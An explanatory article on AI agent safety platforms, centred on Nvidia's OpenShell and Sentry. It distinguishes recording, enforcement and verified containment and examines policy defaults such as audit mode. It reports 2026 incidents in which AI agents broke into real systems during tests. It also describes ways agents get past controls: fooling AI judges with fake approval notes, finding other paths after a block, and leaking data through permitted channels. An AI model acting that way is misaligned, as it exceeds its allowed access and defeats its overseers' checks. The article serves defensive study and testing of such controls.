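# Safety platforms for AI agents: whether they enforce rules or only record, and how to test them independently

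## What agent safety platforms are and what their sellers claim

An agent safety platform is a product that companies use to keep AI agents within set rules, or at least to record what the agents do. An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running code or calling web services. The platform sits between the agent and whatever the agent can reach, such as files, databases, company accounts and the open internet. Some platforms include a separate piece of hardware as well as software. Vendors tend to describe all these products in the same terms of control and governance, although only some of them block forbidden actions.

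Nvidia, the world's largest chip company, announced an agent safety platform on 28 September 2026. The software is free, and more than 100 organisations are working with it. Nvidia also made an unusually specific claim, that the platform could have stopped the best-known AI break-in of the year.

### One task, from instruction to effect

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find out why last night's sales report was empty and to send the sales team a corrected copy.

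A model only takes in and puts out text, so it can't read a file or send an email by itself. The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by running its loop and managing its context and tools. It passes the model an instruction and a list of available tools. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as "read file" and the location of last night's log. Nothing happens outside the model until the harness carries out the call and returns the log's contents to the model as text. The next call might run a script that rebuilds a table, and a later one might send an email. A small job may take ten rounds and a large one many hundreds.

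These calls execute in the runtime, the environment beneath the harness where the agent's code runs. It consists of an operating system with its files, processes and network connection. On an ordinary laptop with no further precautions, an agent can access roughly what its user can. A sandbox is an isolated runtime that limits the files, processes and networks an agent can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's own sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The policy is the agent's written rules. In this example, it might allow reading from the log folder, writing to the report folder and sending mail inside the company, and forbid everything else.

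Now the mail server rejects the table because the file is too large. With its next two tool calls, the model uploads the table to a public file-sharing site and emails the link. The sales team gets its report, but the company's sales figures are now on the open internet, even though no attacker was involved. Nvidia calls this agent drift, which *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) explains as movement away from the operator's instructions because of ambiguous prompts, bugs, missing tools or very long tasks.

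How a platform handles that upload depends on the kind of product it is. Recording means logging actions without stopping any of them, so the upload goes through and appears in the log. Enforcement means checking an action before it takes effect and blocking it if a rule forbids it, so the table never leaves the company. Verified containment means having evidence from tests or proofs, within stated assumptions, that there is no way around the enforcement, whether through another website, another program or another agent. A vendor can ship recording and enforcement as features, but someone has to demonstrate containment.

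### The incidents of summer 2026

Companies had reasons to want such products even before the events of the summer. In describing what its own software was for, Nvidia said agents had moved from answering questions to reading files, running code and carrying out whole workflows across company systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned that agents can have broad access to systems and data, and that their speed makes unexpected behaviour harder to detect. Nvidia had previewed part of its platform in March.

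On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its investigators worked through a log of more than 17,000 events but did not yet know whose agents had produced it.

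Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were its own. Several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it never meant to release, had broken in during an internal test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one, obtained limited private data and acquired credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI, but its customer data and products were unaffected. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. In late August its largest planned such training run was still on hold.

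A safety product that only raises alerts is worth less if staff do not act on them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Another team at OpenAI had noticed disallowed internet access in late May. The agents continued to run even though the company had a record of the trouble weeks before the breach.

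In response to the news, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed its logs of 141,006 evaluation runs. A run is a single test session in which a model works on a set task in a controlled environment that logs its actions (Fortune, 2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They involved six runs, four of which hit the same organisation, and the earliest took place in April, according to company text quoted by Willison (2026). BTW Media reports that Anthropic had stopped the affected tests on 23 July and notified the three organisations on 27 July. Anthropic later acknowledged that in August it had found a fourth case, dating from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

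The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The agent therefore did not have to escape its sandbox. Isolating the sandbox more strictly would have defeated the purpose of the test, and the useful control would have been a rule about what the agent could do with that access.

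More incidents followed in September, including one in which OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government system. By the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, according to unnamed sources cited in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"* (Bomey, 2026).

These cases are better evidence of what an agent can do to its surroundings than of how often an office agent will try, so a company that wants an agent to fix its sales reports can't judge its own risk directly from them. In the July and August disclosures, the models were working on hacking tasks with their usual cyber safeguards reduced or switched off so that testers could measure their full ability. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on the same test can fall more than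 a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and standing instructions.

### What Nvidia announced

Nvidia presented its platform as an answer to these breakouts. In a blog post on launch day, Nvidia (2026) compared agents to web pages. It argued that the web became safe because browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages and isolated each page in its own sandbox, not because developers promised to be good. *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) reports the company's conclusion that agents circumvent limits in prompts and applications too easily, so the rules also need to be built into the computing environment and the hardware. The comparison supports the principle that a check should not depend on the good behaviour of whatever it checks. It gives less reason to expect that the sandbox will hold, since attackers have kept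 finding ways out of browser sandboxes too.

OpenShell, one of the platform's two parts, is an open-source runtime that puts each agent in a sandbox and applies a policy to it. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a supervisor program attached to each sandbox checks outgoing requests against the policy, while controls in the kernel, the core of the operating system, limit which files and processes the agent can use. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to the chat service Slack, where users review an agent's activity and approve or reject its requests for more permissions. OpenShell runs on Nvidia's Vera processors and on chips from Intel and Arm. What it blocks depends on its settings.

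Sentry, the other part, is an optional monitor that runs on Nvidia's BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a separate processor on a server's network card that can inspect and block traffic. The monitor runs separately because an agent that takes over its machine also gains power over any monitor there, while a monitor on another processor should survive. Nvidia says Sentry watches agents continuously and can quarantine or stop one within milliseconds if it leaves its permitted boundaries.

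The organisations working with the platform include Microsoft, Anthropic, SAP, Salesforce and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Working with the platform does not necessarily mean that a company runs its own agents under these controls. Kobie (2026), in *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*, notes that OpenAI is not on the list. At the top of a press release dated 1 December, Nvidia named ten American adopters of OpenShell. They include IBM, Databricks, Palantir and ServiceNow, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

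The boldest claim came from Justin Boitano, the Nvidia vice-president responsible for enterprise computing, who told reporters at a briefing that the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face. In the fuller version that Kobie quotes from Reuters, Boitano based this claim on what Nvidia knows of the incident and assumed that frontier labs had been using the platform for model evaluation early on. The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, words the claim more strongly in its opening, which describes a system that Nvidia "says would have prevented" the breach. It quotes Boitano's "could" further down. Asked whether OpenAI or Anthropic planned to monitor their training runs with the system, Boitano referred reporters to the two companies.

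### Four claims in one announcement

Nvidia's statements contain at least four separate claims, and a product can meet one while failing another. Boitano's remark about Hugging Face is true only if all four hold. The platform would have had to monitor what the agents were doing, refuse the forbidden steps, cut the agents off before they did harm, and withstand their attempts to get around it.

Sellers claim that their platforms record everything an agent does. In a press release quoted by Bomey, Nvidia promises a system that "traces all actions" by agents running on Vera processors. For the sales report, that would mean an entry for the log file, the script, the upload and the email. A log can't show which actions it missed, so to check this claim a tester has to compare it with a second, independent record of what the agent did.

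Nvidia also claims that its OpenShell software enforces rules. According to the product page, every action passes through policy enforcement, access is denied by default, and decisions are made outside the agent's own process, where the model's output cannot influence them. To verify enforcement, a tester must attempt the forbidden upload and then check whether the table arrived at the file-sharing site, because a log entry marked "denied" proves only that the software recorded a denial. The policy in force must also prohibit the upload. If the company's policy permits uploads to any website, OpenShell will let the sales figures out even when it works as designed.

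The meaning of quarantine "in milliseconds" depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when Sentry flags an agent, the figure excludes the time Sentry needs to detect the offence. At OpenAI, the delay after the June alert came from a human judgement that the test could continue. Automatic quarantine would have removed that delay only if the monitor had classed the activity as serious enough to act on, and a monitor that classes too much as serious will keep interrupting legitimate work. Speed is still useful. Since the breach, OpenAI expects its responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and a fast agent can do a great deal in that time. But quarantine only stops later actions and cannot undo the one that triggered the alert. A small file can reach a public website in well under a second. The relevant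 measurement is therefore the time from the first forbidden action to the last effect outside the sandbox.

Another claim is containment, meaning that the agent cannot get round the platform's controls. Abinaya reports that Nvidia is promoting controls outside the agent's environment that the agent "cannot modify or bypass". This is the hardest of the four claims to support because it covers every path, including those that nobody has thought of. A thousand blocked uploads do not establish it. The evidence would have to be either a determined search for a way out, by people and models at least as capable as the agent, or a mathematical proof about some part of the system, with the assumptions stated in both cases. Ordinary testing has already proved insufficient once, when a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated failed to hold its agents in July.

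## Telling recording, enforcement and verified containment apart

The same software can block one kind of action and only log another, so a product's name rarely shows whether it records, enforces or contains. Classification therefore applies to a single control over a single kind of effect, such as the check on uploads in the sales-report example. Five questions are usually enough to classify a control.

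- Does the control act before the effect or after it? Stopping the agent once the table has left the company counts as after.
- Can the agent avoid or alter the control? A rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it. A check in the harness is firmer, but developers build some harnesses so that plugins can replace their parts. Nvidia's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* gives this as a reason not to rest a guarantee on the harness.
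- Does every path to the effect cross the control? The place where a system checks an action and can stop it is the enforcement point. A table can leave through the upload tool, but also through a line in a script or an email attachment, and an enforcement point on one of these does nothing about the others.
- What happens when the control breaks? A control that fails open lets actions through, and a control that fails closed stops them. Nvidia recommends choosing a safer state in advance, which for machinery that has to keep running may not be a full stop.
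- Who can change the rules? An agent that can rewrite its own policy file has no rules. If an employee can approve the agent's requests for more access in Slack, the policy is about as strict as that employee on a busy afternoon. An administrator can also leave a rule in audit mode, the default for some OpenShell rules, in which the software logs a violation and lets the action go ahead.

Enforcement, unlike recording, must act before an agent's action takes effect, through a control that the agent can neither avoid nor alter. Verified containment also requires evidence that every path the agent could take goes through such a control, even when parts of the system fail. A vendor can usually use a diagram to show when a control acts. Showing that every path is covered is much harder, and computer scientists were working on that problem half a century before anyone sold an agent platform.

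### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer on which they could all write and run programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's advice on stopping a malicious user with a legitimate account. An AI agent that can write and run code is in much the same position as that user, though "malicious" may not be the right word for it.

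The panel favoured a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements. The monitor must be tamperproof, since its decisions mean nothing if a user can change them. The system must invoke it every time, because any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards. The monitor must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

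Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, a kind of reference monitoring. But to read or write a file, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system did not meet the requirements for a monitor either. With its supporting software, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and security testers had already broken into it several times.

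An agent's harness can fail in the same way. Suppose the harness checks each tool call against a list that lets the agent run scripts. The agent writes a script that opens its own connection to the file-sharing site, but the harness checks only the call to run the script, which is permitted. Moving the check into the kernel and a network proxy, a program that relays outgoing traffic, catches the connection whichever program opens it. The drawback is the size of the trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. It now includes the kernel, and a modern kernel is far bigger than the system Anderson judged too big.

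### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that met all of Anderson's requirements could not enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered mechanisms that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A safety property, in this sense, is a rule that some bad thing must never happen, and later steps can't undo a violation. Formally, a rule P is a safety property if every run σ that violates P has some step i such that σ[..i], the run up to that step, violates P however it continues.

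Take the rule "send nothing after reading a file", and a shortened run of the sales agent:

FileRead → RunScript → Send

The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" on FileRead. RunScript is harmless in either state. Send is not permitted in "file read", so the monitor halts the agent before the upload. No later action by the agent could have made the upload acceptable.

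Now take the rule "every payment is followed by the service", and a run that so far has one step:

Pay

This run has not yet satisfied the rule, but it still could, since Pay → Serve is allowed. If a monitor halts the seller here, the customer is certain to have paid for nothing, but if it waits, it may wait forever. Halting doesn't help at any step, because the seller could still serve the customer later. The closest rule that Schneider's monitors can enforce is that the seller may do nothing except serve after a payment, and a seller can comply with that by doing nothing. Much of what companies want from agents has the same form as the original rule, such as answering every complaint or deleting a customer's data once the job is done, and a monitor that can only stop an agent from acting can't make it do these things.

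Adding a deadline does not always make such a rule enforceable. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for this file" is a safety property, because the 61st second of waiting is a definite violation. But halting the program does not stop the clock, so a monitor can enforce the limit only if it is measured in program steps instead of seconds.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than halt the program. The paper models such a monitor as an edit automaton, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. In the payment example, an edit automaton holds back Pay, reports to the program that the payment went through, and releases both actions once Serve arrives. If Serve never arrives, no money moves and the rule holds. Databases treat transactions in much the same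 way.

For agents, the gain from editing is smaller than it looks. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to have sent it. An earlier report, *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), found that if every valid action has to go through before the program takes its next step, a monitor that edits actions can enforce only safety properties, unless something else already restricts what the program can do. Agents usually work like that, since the harness returns each tool's output to the model before the next call. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) finds the same limit for agents with irreversible tools. No gate can recall a payment that has gone out, and blocking it would spoil the runs in which a confirmation was about to follow.

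Holding effects back works when they stay inside the sandbox. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system, built largely at Google DeepMind, that runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy. The system infers what the command tried to do from its requests to the kernel, then commits or discards the changes.

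Tether also tracks where sensitive data has gone. In the developers' example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies the company's confidential inventory into the report file, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the data also copies its "sensitive" label. According to Sistla and colleagues, OpenShell and the rule language Cedar evaluate each action on its own. Such a check has to treat identical commands alike, so it either blocks the harmless report or allows the inventory to be uploaded.

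The labels cause some false alarms. Schneider showed that no monitor can enforce a ban on information flow exactly, because whether one value reveals another depends partly on what would have happened in other runs, and a monitor observes only one. To be safe, Tether treats any script that reads one file and later writes another as having copied data from the first to the second. A text search over the whole disk can therefore count as reading every secret on the machine, and such reads caused 17 of the system's 74 false alarms.

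### Rules that need a judge

The rule "Never contact this host" is easy to enforce because every connection has a destination, which one enforcement point on the network can check against a list. "Do not mislead the customer" has no such enforcement point. An agent sends misleading and honest emails through the same call, and every sentence in a misleading email may be true. The agent may also mislead by leaving something out of three separate replies, in which case there is no single action to block.

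Ray uses an assistant that handles email and payments to distinguish rules that software can check exactly from rules that require judgment. Software can check exactly whether transfers to one recipient exceed a daily cap, or whether the assistant sends anything after the user has revoked its access. Whether an email contains personal information depends on its meaning, so someone or something has to judge it. If the judge is another AI model, the rule becomes a probabilistic filter that will miss some violations and block some permitted actions. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

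A judge that misses few attacks can also block most ordinary work. Ray gave 23 judge models 97 ordinary instructions and 35 attacks. When calibrated to miss at most 5% of attacks, every judge blocked everything. With a target of 10%, a small open model called Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary instructions. Some of this overblocking comes from having so few attacks to calibrate on, but a live trial of 949 episodes had a similar result. A strict judge cut successful attacks on a small agent from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it stopped 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. The judges were also easy to fool with a short note that claimed an administrator's approval, which raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points in 8 of the 11 models that Ray tested for this.

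Stronger judges do better. Sistla and colleagues tested Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent in which a second model, here Claude Sonnet 5, reviews proposed commands. It caught 91.6% of 344 attacks and flagged 9.7% of harmless runs. With Tether's written policy in its instructions, it flagged only 3.5% of harmless runs but caught slightly fewer attacks (89.2%). The reviewer could also reach different verdicts on the same run.

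Even a low miss rate adds up over a long task. If a judge has an independent 2% chance of missing each forbidden action, an agent that makes 50 attempts gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and an agent may learn from refusals. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a model that found other unsafe paths after a guard blocked the direct one.

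Tether blocked all 344 attacks and raised false alarms on 4.7% of harmless runs. The comparison favors Tether because it included only attacks whose actions Tether could trace, and its developers had refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks. They also report that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require interpreting the content, which no formal monitor can do. For rules about meaning, a fallible judge may be the only automatic check available. Using such a judge still counts as enforcement if it acts before the agent's action takes effect, but a vendor that sells one should state its miss and false-alarm rates.

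### Harm through permitted actions

Data can still leak when a rule is easy to check and the check works perfectly. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it passes nothing back to the program's owner. Even if unauthorised file access is blocked, the program can leave data in storage that its owner can read. It can also use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, by encoding a message in the amount charged. Finally, it can use covert channels, which were never meant for communication. For instance, it can alternate between computing and disk work while another program detects the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

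Lampson says that a program is confined if it can call nothing outside itself, but he dismisses this rule as impractical. A less strict approach is to let the customer determine what goes into each channel that could leak information, including the bill. Where that takes too many resources, the customer can at least limit how much information each channel carries. For example, a strict format for bills cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Lampson doubts that there is a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

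An agent can leak data through channels it is allowed to use. Suppose the sales agent may look up exchange rates on one approved website. Whoever runs the site can log every lookup, so the agent could reveal the sales total by encoding it in the order in which it requests currencies. Every request would pass the network check because the host is permitted. The company could replace free access to the site with a tool that fetches the same fixed set of rates once a day, which leaves very little room to encode a message. But a vendor's promise that no data can leave can only cover the channels that somebody has thought of.

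Permitted actions can also do damage without leaking anything. An agent that is allowed to edit a program can put a fault in it, and Sistla and colleagues list this among the attacks that no formal monitor can prevent. Nvidia warns that a permitted call to an API, a service that other programs can call, may still move data or start new computing resources outside the intended controls. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* distinguishes the safety of individual actions, which most existing systems check, from the safety of the whole task, which no current system ensures reliably at scale. The remaining defences are to give the agent fewer permissions and to have someone check the result.

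### What "verified" can mean

Vendors can mean quite different things by "verified". Often they mean adversarial testing, in which people or models try to break out. A successful attack is conclusive and shows the developers what to repair. A failed one is hard to interpret. Anderson wrote that when the Air Force's "tiger teams" of testers found nothing, the security of the system was simply unknown, because the result depended so much on who was on the team. (None of the teams that Anderson knew of had failed.)

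Tether's developers had a Gemini model attack their system on ten tasks. The Gemini model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the developers fixed gaps, including one involving hard links, which give a file a second name. The 40% is more informative than the 0%, which covers only one attacker, ten tasks and the attacks that Tether was built to model. Another AI model screened out all other attacks.

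A machine-checked proof is stronger evidence, if its assumptions hold. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes it as the first general-purpose kernel with a full proof of functional correctness, which its developers presented in 2009. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do and proved that a more detailed, executable specification matches it. They then proved that the C code matches the executable specification, with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checking the steps. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the kernel at about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. That is small enough to meet Anderson's size requirement, but the survey adds that complex parts such as memory management lie outside both the kernel and the proof.

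The proof also rests on assumptions, which *HYDRA* (2017) lists: the assembly code and start-up code are correct, the hardware works as specified and nobody has tampered with it, and devices that write directly to memory are switched off or trustworthy. The last is a strong assumption for an AI server full of network cards and accelerators. The proof also assumes that nothing leaks through timing, so it doesn't cover some of Lampson's covert channels. It applies only to seL4's code, so a vendor whose product runs on Linux can't rely on it.

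Developers can also prove properties of a policy. Tether's developers proved seven that hold for runs of any length, including that an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data can't raise its own privileges. A language model helped write the proofs and the proof checker Lean verified them, which weakens the objection that proofs take too much human labour. But the theorems are about abstract actions such as "read" and "upload". The software that translates real commands into those actions is part of the trusted computing base, and the attacks had exposed holes in it. The developers also exclude kernel exploits and sandbox escapes from their claim. So they have verified the policy, but would need more evidence to claim verified containment. A buyer can still use their paper as a model for stating such a claim, since it sets out what they proved and what they assumed.

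Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. Typically the machine computes a short fingerprint of the software as it starts and signs it with a key that stays inside the chip. Someone elsewhere can then compare the fingerprint with that of the version they tested. A match is good evidence that the software isn't a doctored or outdated copy, but it doesn't show that the rules are right. A server whose policy allows uploads to every website can still pass attestation. Including the policy file in the fingerprint shows which policy is in force, but someone still has to read the policy to judge it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly notes that a rule engine that always gives the same answer to the same question can be wrong every time if a rule is wrong or an exception is missing.

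### What a record is good for

Recording gives the weakest protection of the three levels, but a company can't do without it. Hugging Face and Anthropic both relied on stored logs to work out what agents had done in this year's incidents. Records also help with recovery, since they show which credentials an agent has touched and staff therefore need to replace.

Audit mode is also useful for writing rules. Nobody knows in advance everything an agent legitimately needs, but a few weeks in audit mode will produce a list. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years of work. A company that starts by blocking will probably block the wrong things, and its staff may then switch the product off.

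A log is reliable evidence only if the agent can't edit it. An agent might delete a log kept inside its sandbox. Nvidia advises customers to keep unchangeable records below the security boundary, out of the agent's reach. What a log contains also depends on where it is recorded. A log in the harness might contain only "run script", while one recorded at the kernel or the network would include the connection that the script opened. Even a complete log can fail to reveal a leak. Lampson observed that data theft generally leaves no sign. For example, if an agent encodes a message in a series of currency lookups, the log shows only the lookups.

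### The three levels compared

The table applies the three levels to the forbidden upload from the sales-report example.

| Level | What happens to the upload | Evidence the claim needs | What that evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The table leaves the company and the log gains an entry | A second, independent record of the same run that matches the log, and failed attempts by the agent to change the log | That anything would have stopped the upload, or that no data left by a route the log does not cover |
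| Enforcement | The check stops the upload before the table leaves | Real attempts at the upload under the company's own settings, with a look at the receiving end; a test of what happens when the check breaks; for an AI judge, its miss and false-alarm rates | That no other path exists, that the rule is the right one, or that permitted actions are harmless |
| Verified containment | The upload meets a working check on every path within the stated scope | A determined search for a way out by capable people and models, or a machine-checked proof, with the assumptions and the trusted computing base written down; attestation that the running software is the version under test | Anything outside the assumptions, such as faulty hardware or a timing channel; whether the policy is right; whether permitted actions are harmless |

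## Reading the settings: what Nvidia's OpenShell blocks and what it only logs

OpenShell enforces some rules and only records breaches of others, depending on its settings. An agent in an OpenShell sandbox can't connect to a host (a named machine on the network) unless the policy lists that host. But rules about what the agent may do on a listed host are in audit mode by default, so OpenShell logs a request that breaks them and still forwards it.

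Both defaults appear in Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, as it stood on 21 November 2026. The guide divides the controls into four layers. Operators, who run the sandboxes, set most of the controls in a policy file written in YAML, a plain-text format for settings.

| Layer | Enforcement point | Default | What an operator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
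| Network | A proxy and a rule engine outside the agent's process | No connections to unlisted hosts; request rules on listed hosts in audit mode | Hosts, permitted programs, request rules and their mode, all while the agent is running |
| Files | Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel | System folders read-only; working and temporary folders writable | The lists of folders, but only by creating a new sandbox |
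| Processes | Seccomp, a kernel filter on system calls, plus an account without administrator rights | Always on | The account the agent runs under, never an administrator's; not the filter |
| Credentials | The network proxy, which swaps placeholders for real keys | No credentials | Which services' keys to attach, while the agent is running |

OpenShell locks the file and process settings when it creates a sandbox, so an operator can change them only by destroying the sandbox and creating a new one. This is inconvenient, but it means nobody can hastily approve a running agent's access to another folder.

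### Connecting to a host

Suppose the sales agent runs a Python script that tries to upload the table to a file-sharing site. The script has no network connection of its own, so its request goes over a private channel to the sandbox's supervisor, which runs the proxy and consults a rule engine called OPA. OPA looks for a policy entry that matches the host, the port (a numbered connection point on that host) and the program trying to connect. If it finds none, the proxy refuses the connection.

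The script can't bypass the proxy by ignoring the machine's proxy settings. On Docker and Podman, two common systems for running software in containers, OpenShell turns off networking in the agent's container, and it gives a virtual machine no network device. Even when a request matches the policy, the proxy looks up the host's IP address and refuses internal addresses that the policy has not declared. It always refuses the address range used to provide information about cloud machines.

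The check on programs also fails closed. OpenShell fingerprints each program's file the first time it sees it, and refuses the connection if the fingerprint later changes or the evidence conflicts. But an entry can match either the program that opens the connection or one that launched it, so a company that lists its agent's main program for a host also allows every script the agent starts. Listing Python is no stricter, because the agent can write any Python script and OpenShell identifies only the interpreter.

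Although hosts are "denied by default", a new sandbox may already allow several. An operator who creates a sandbox without supplying a policy may get one that comes with Nvidia's community image. According to Nvidia's *Default Policy Reference*, as of May 2026 this policy let Anthropic's Claude Code work without any changes, but OpenAI's Codex could not reach its own model. Nvidia says on a promotional page that the policy also opens hosts for common development work such as installing packages.

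If an operator approves the agent's request to reach an unlisted host, the approval lasts until somebody destroys the sandbox, so the agent can keep using a host that was approved for a single download.

### Requests to a listed host

Once the agent can connect to a host, the policy's other fields determine what it can do there. Every web request has a method, such as GET to fetch something or DELETE to remove it, and a path that names the thing to fetch or remove. If the host's entry contains `protocol: rest`, the proxy compares each request's method and path with the operator's rules. Other `protocol` values cover WebSocket, which keeps a two-way connection open, and GraphQL, in which the body of the request names the operation.

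Without a `protocol` field, the proxy applies no request rules. Nvidia says the proxy still decrypts web traffic and checks that each request is addressed to the permitted host, but it accepts any method and path.

Operators can write the rules one by one or choose a preset. Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference* defines the `read-only` preset as allowing GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which fetch data or information about it. The `read-write` preset adds POST, PUT and PATCH, which submit or change data. Only the `full` preset allows DELETE.

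The `enforcement` field then determines whether the proxy blocks a request that breaks the rules (`enforce`) or only logs the violation (`audit`, the default). Nvidia recommends starting in audit mode to learn what traffic the agent produces and check that the rules are right, then switching to enforce mode. It lists enforcing before auditing among its "common mistakes", because a wrong rule can break the agent's workflow. The list doesn't include leaving a sandbox in audit mode, although Nvidia's guide warns elsewhere that audit mode doesn't prevent unauthorised actions.

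Audit mode helps with writing rules, but that is a weak reason to make it the default, because the default also applies to operators who forgot the setting or never knew about it. If a rule in enforce mode is wrong, the agent stops working and somebody looks into it, whereas forgetting to leave audit mode causes no obvious failure.

Nvidia tells customers on its promotional page that they don't need an audit-only phase for connections, because OpenShell blocks from the first attempt and they can add a missing host when a refusal shows up in the log. The same method would work for requests, but the refusals might annoy operators enough that they choose `full` or drop the `protocol` field. That would leave them with less protection than starting in audit mode and promptly switching to enforcement.

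### One DELETE request under four policies

Suppose nobody has asked the sales agent to delete anything, but it sends `DELETE /reports/41` to the company's report server, here called `reports.example`. Its account on the server has permission to delete reports.

In case (a), the policy lists only a site for exchange rates:

```yaml
network_policies:
  exchange_rates:
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/python3
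    endpoints:
      - host: rates.example
        port: 443
```

In case (b), the policy lists the report server but has no `protocol` field:

```yaml
network_policies:
  sales_reports:
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/python3
    endpoints:
      - host: reports.example
        port: 443
```

In case (c), the operator has added inspection and the read-only preset:

```yaml
network_policies:
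  sales_reports:
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/python3
    endpoints:
      - host: reports.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        access: read-only
```

Case (d) has one more line:

```yaml
network_policies:
  sales_reports:
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/python3
    endpoints:
      - host: reports.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        access: read-only
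        enforcement: enforce
```

| Case | What the proxy does | What the log shows | Report 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Unlisted host | Refuses the connection | A denied connection, with the program, host and reason | Still there |
| (b) Listed, no protocol | Forwards the request without applying request rules | No violation, since there was no rule to break | Deleted |
| (c) Read-only, enforcement unset | Notices that DELETE breaks the rule and forwards it | A violation | Deleted |
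| (d) Read-only, enforce | Answers "403 Forbidden" and does not forward the request | A denied request, with the method and path | Still there |

Nvidia's tutorial *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* demonstrates cases (a) and (d), using GitHub's API as the host. A request to GitHub fails at first because the policy lists no hosts. After the operator adds GitHub with read-only access in enforce mode, a GET request succeeds, but the proxy returns a 403 for a POST request that would have created an issue.

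Case (c) is the most likely to mislead an auditor. The file contains the words "read-only", and the proxy inspects the request and correctly classifies it as forbidden, but the server still deletes the report. Nvidia promises compliance teams that a policy file has no "hidden defaults outside the file". However, if an operator leaves out the `enforcement` line, such a default sets the mode.

### Nvidia's own sample policy

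In May 2026, the *Policy Schema Reference* ended with a sample policy that contained case (c). The policy's GitHub entry sets `enforcement: enforce`. Its entry for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, has `protocol: rest` and `access: read-only` but no `enforcement` field. Publishing to npm uses the PUT method, which `read-only` does not allow. Under the documented default, OpenShell would log the upload and forward it, and the registry would accept it if the request carried a valid credential.

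A month earlier, Nvidia's version of the same sample had no `protocol` field for npm either, which made it case (b). Nvidia then added inspection to the entry without making it block anything. Nothing shows whether the omission was deliberate, but it is an easy one to make, because the reference's description of the omitted field explains both values and doesn't say which is the default.

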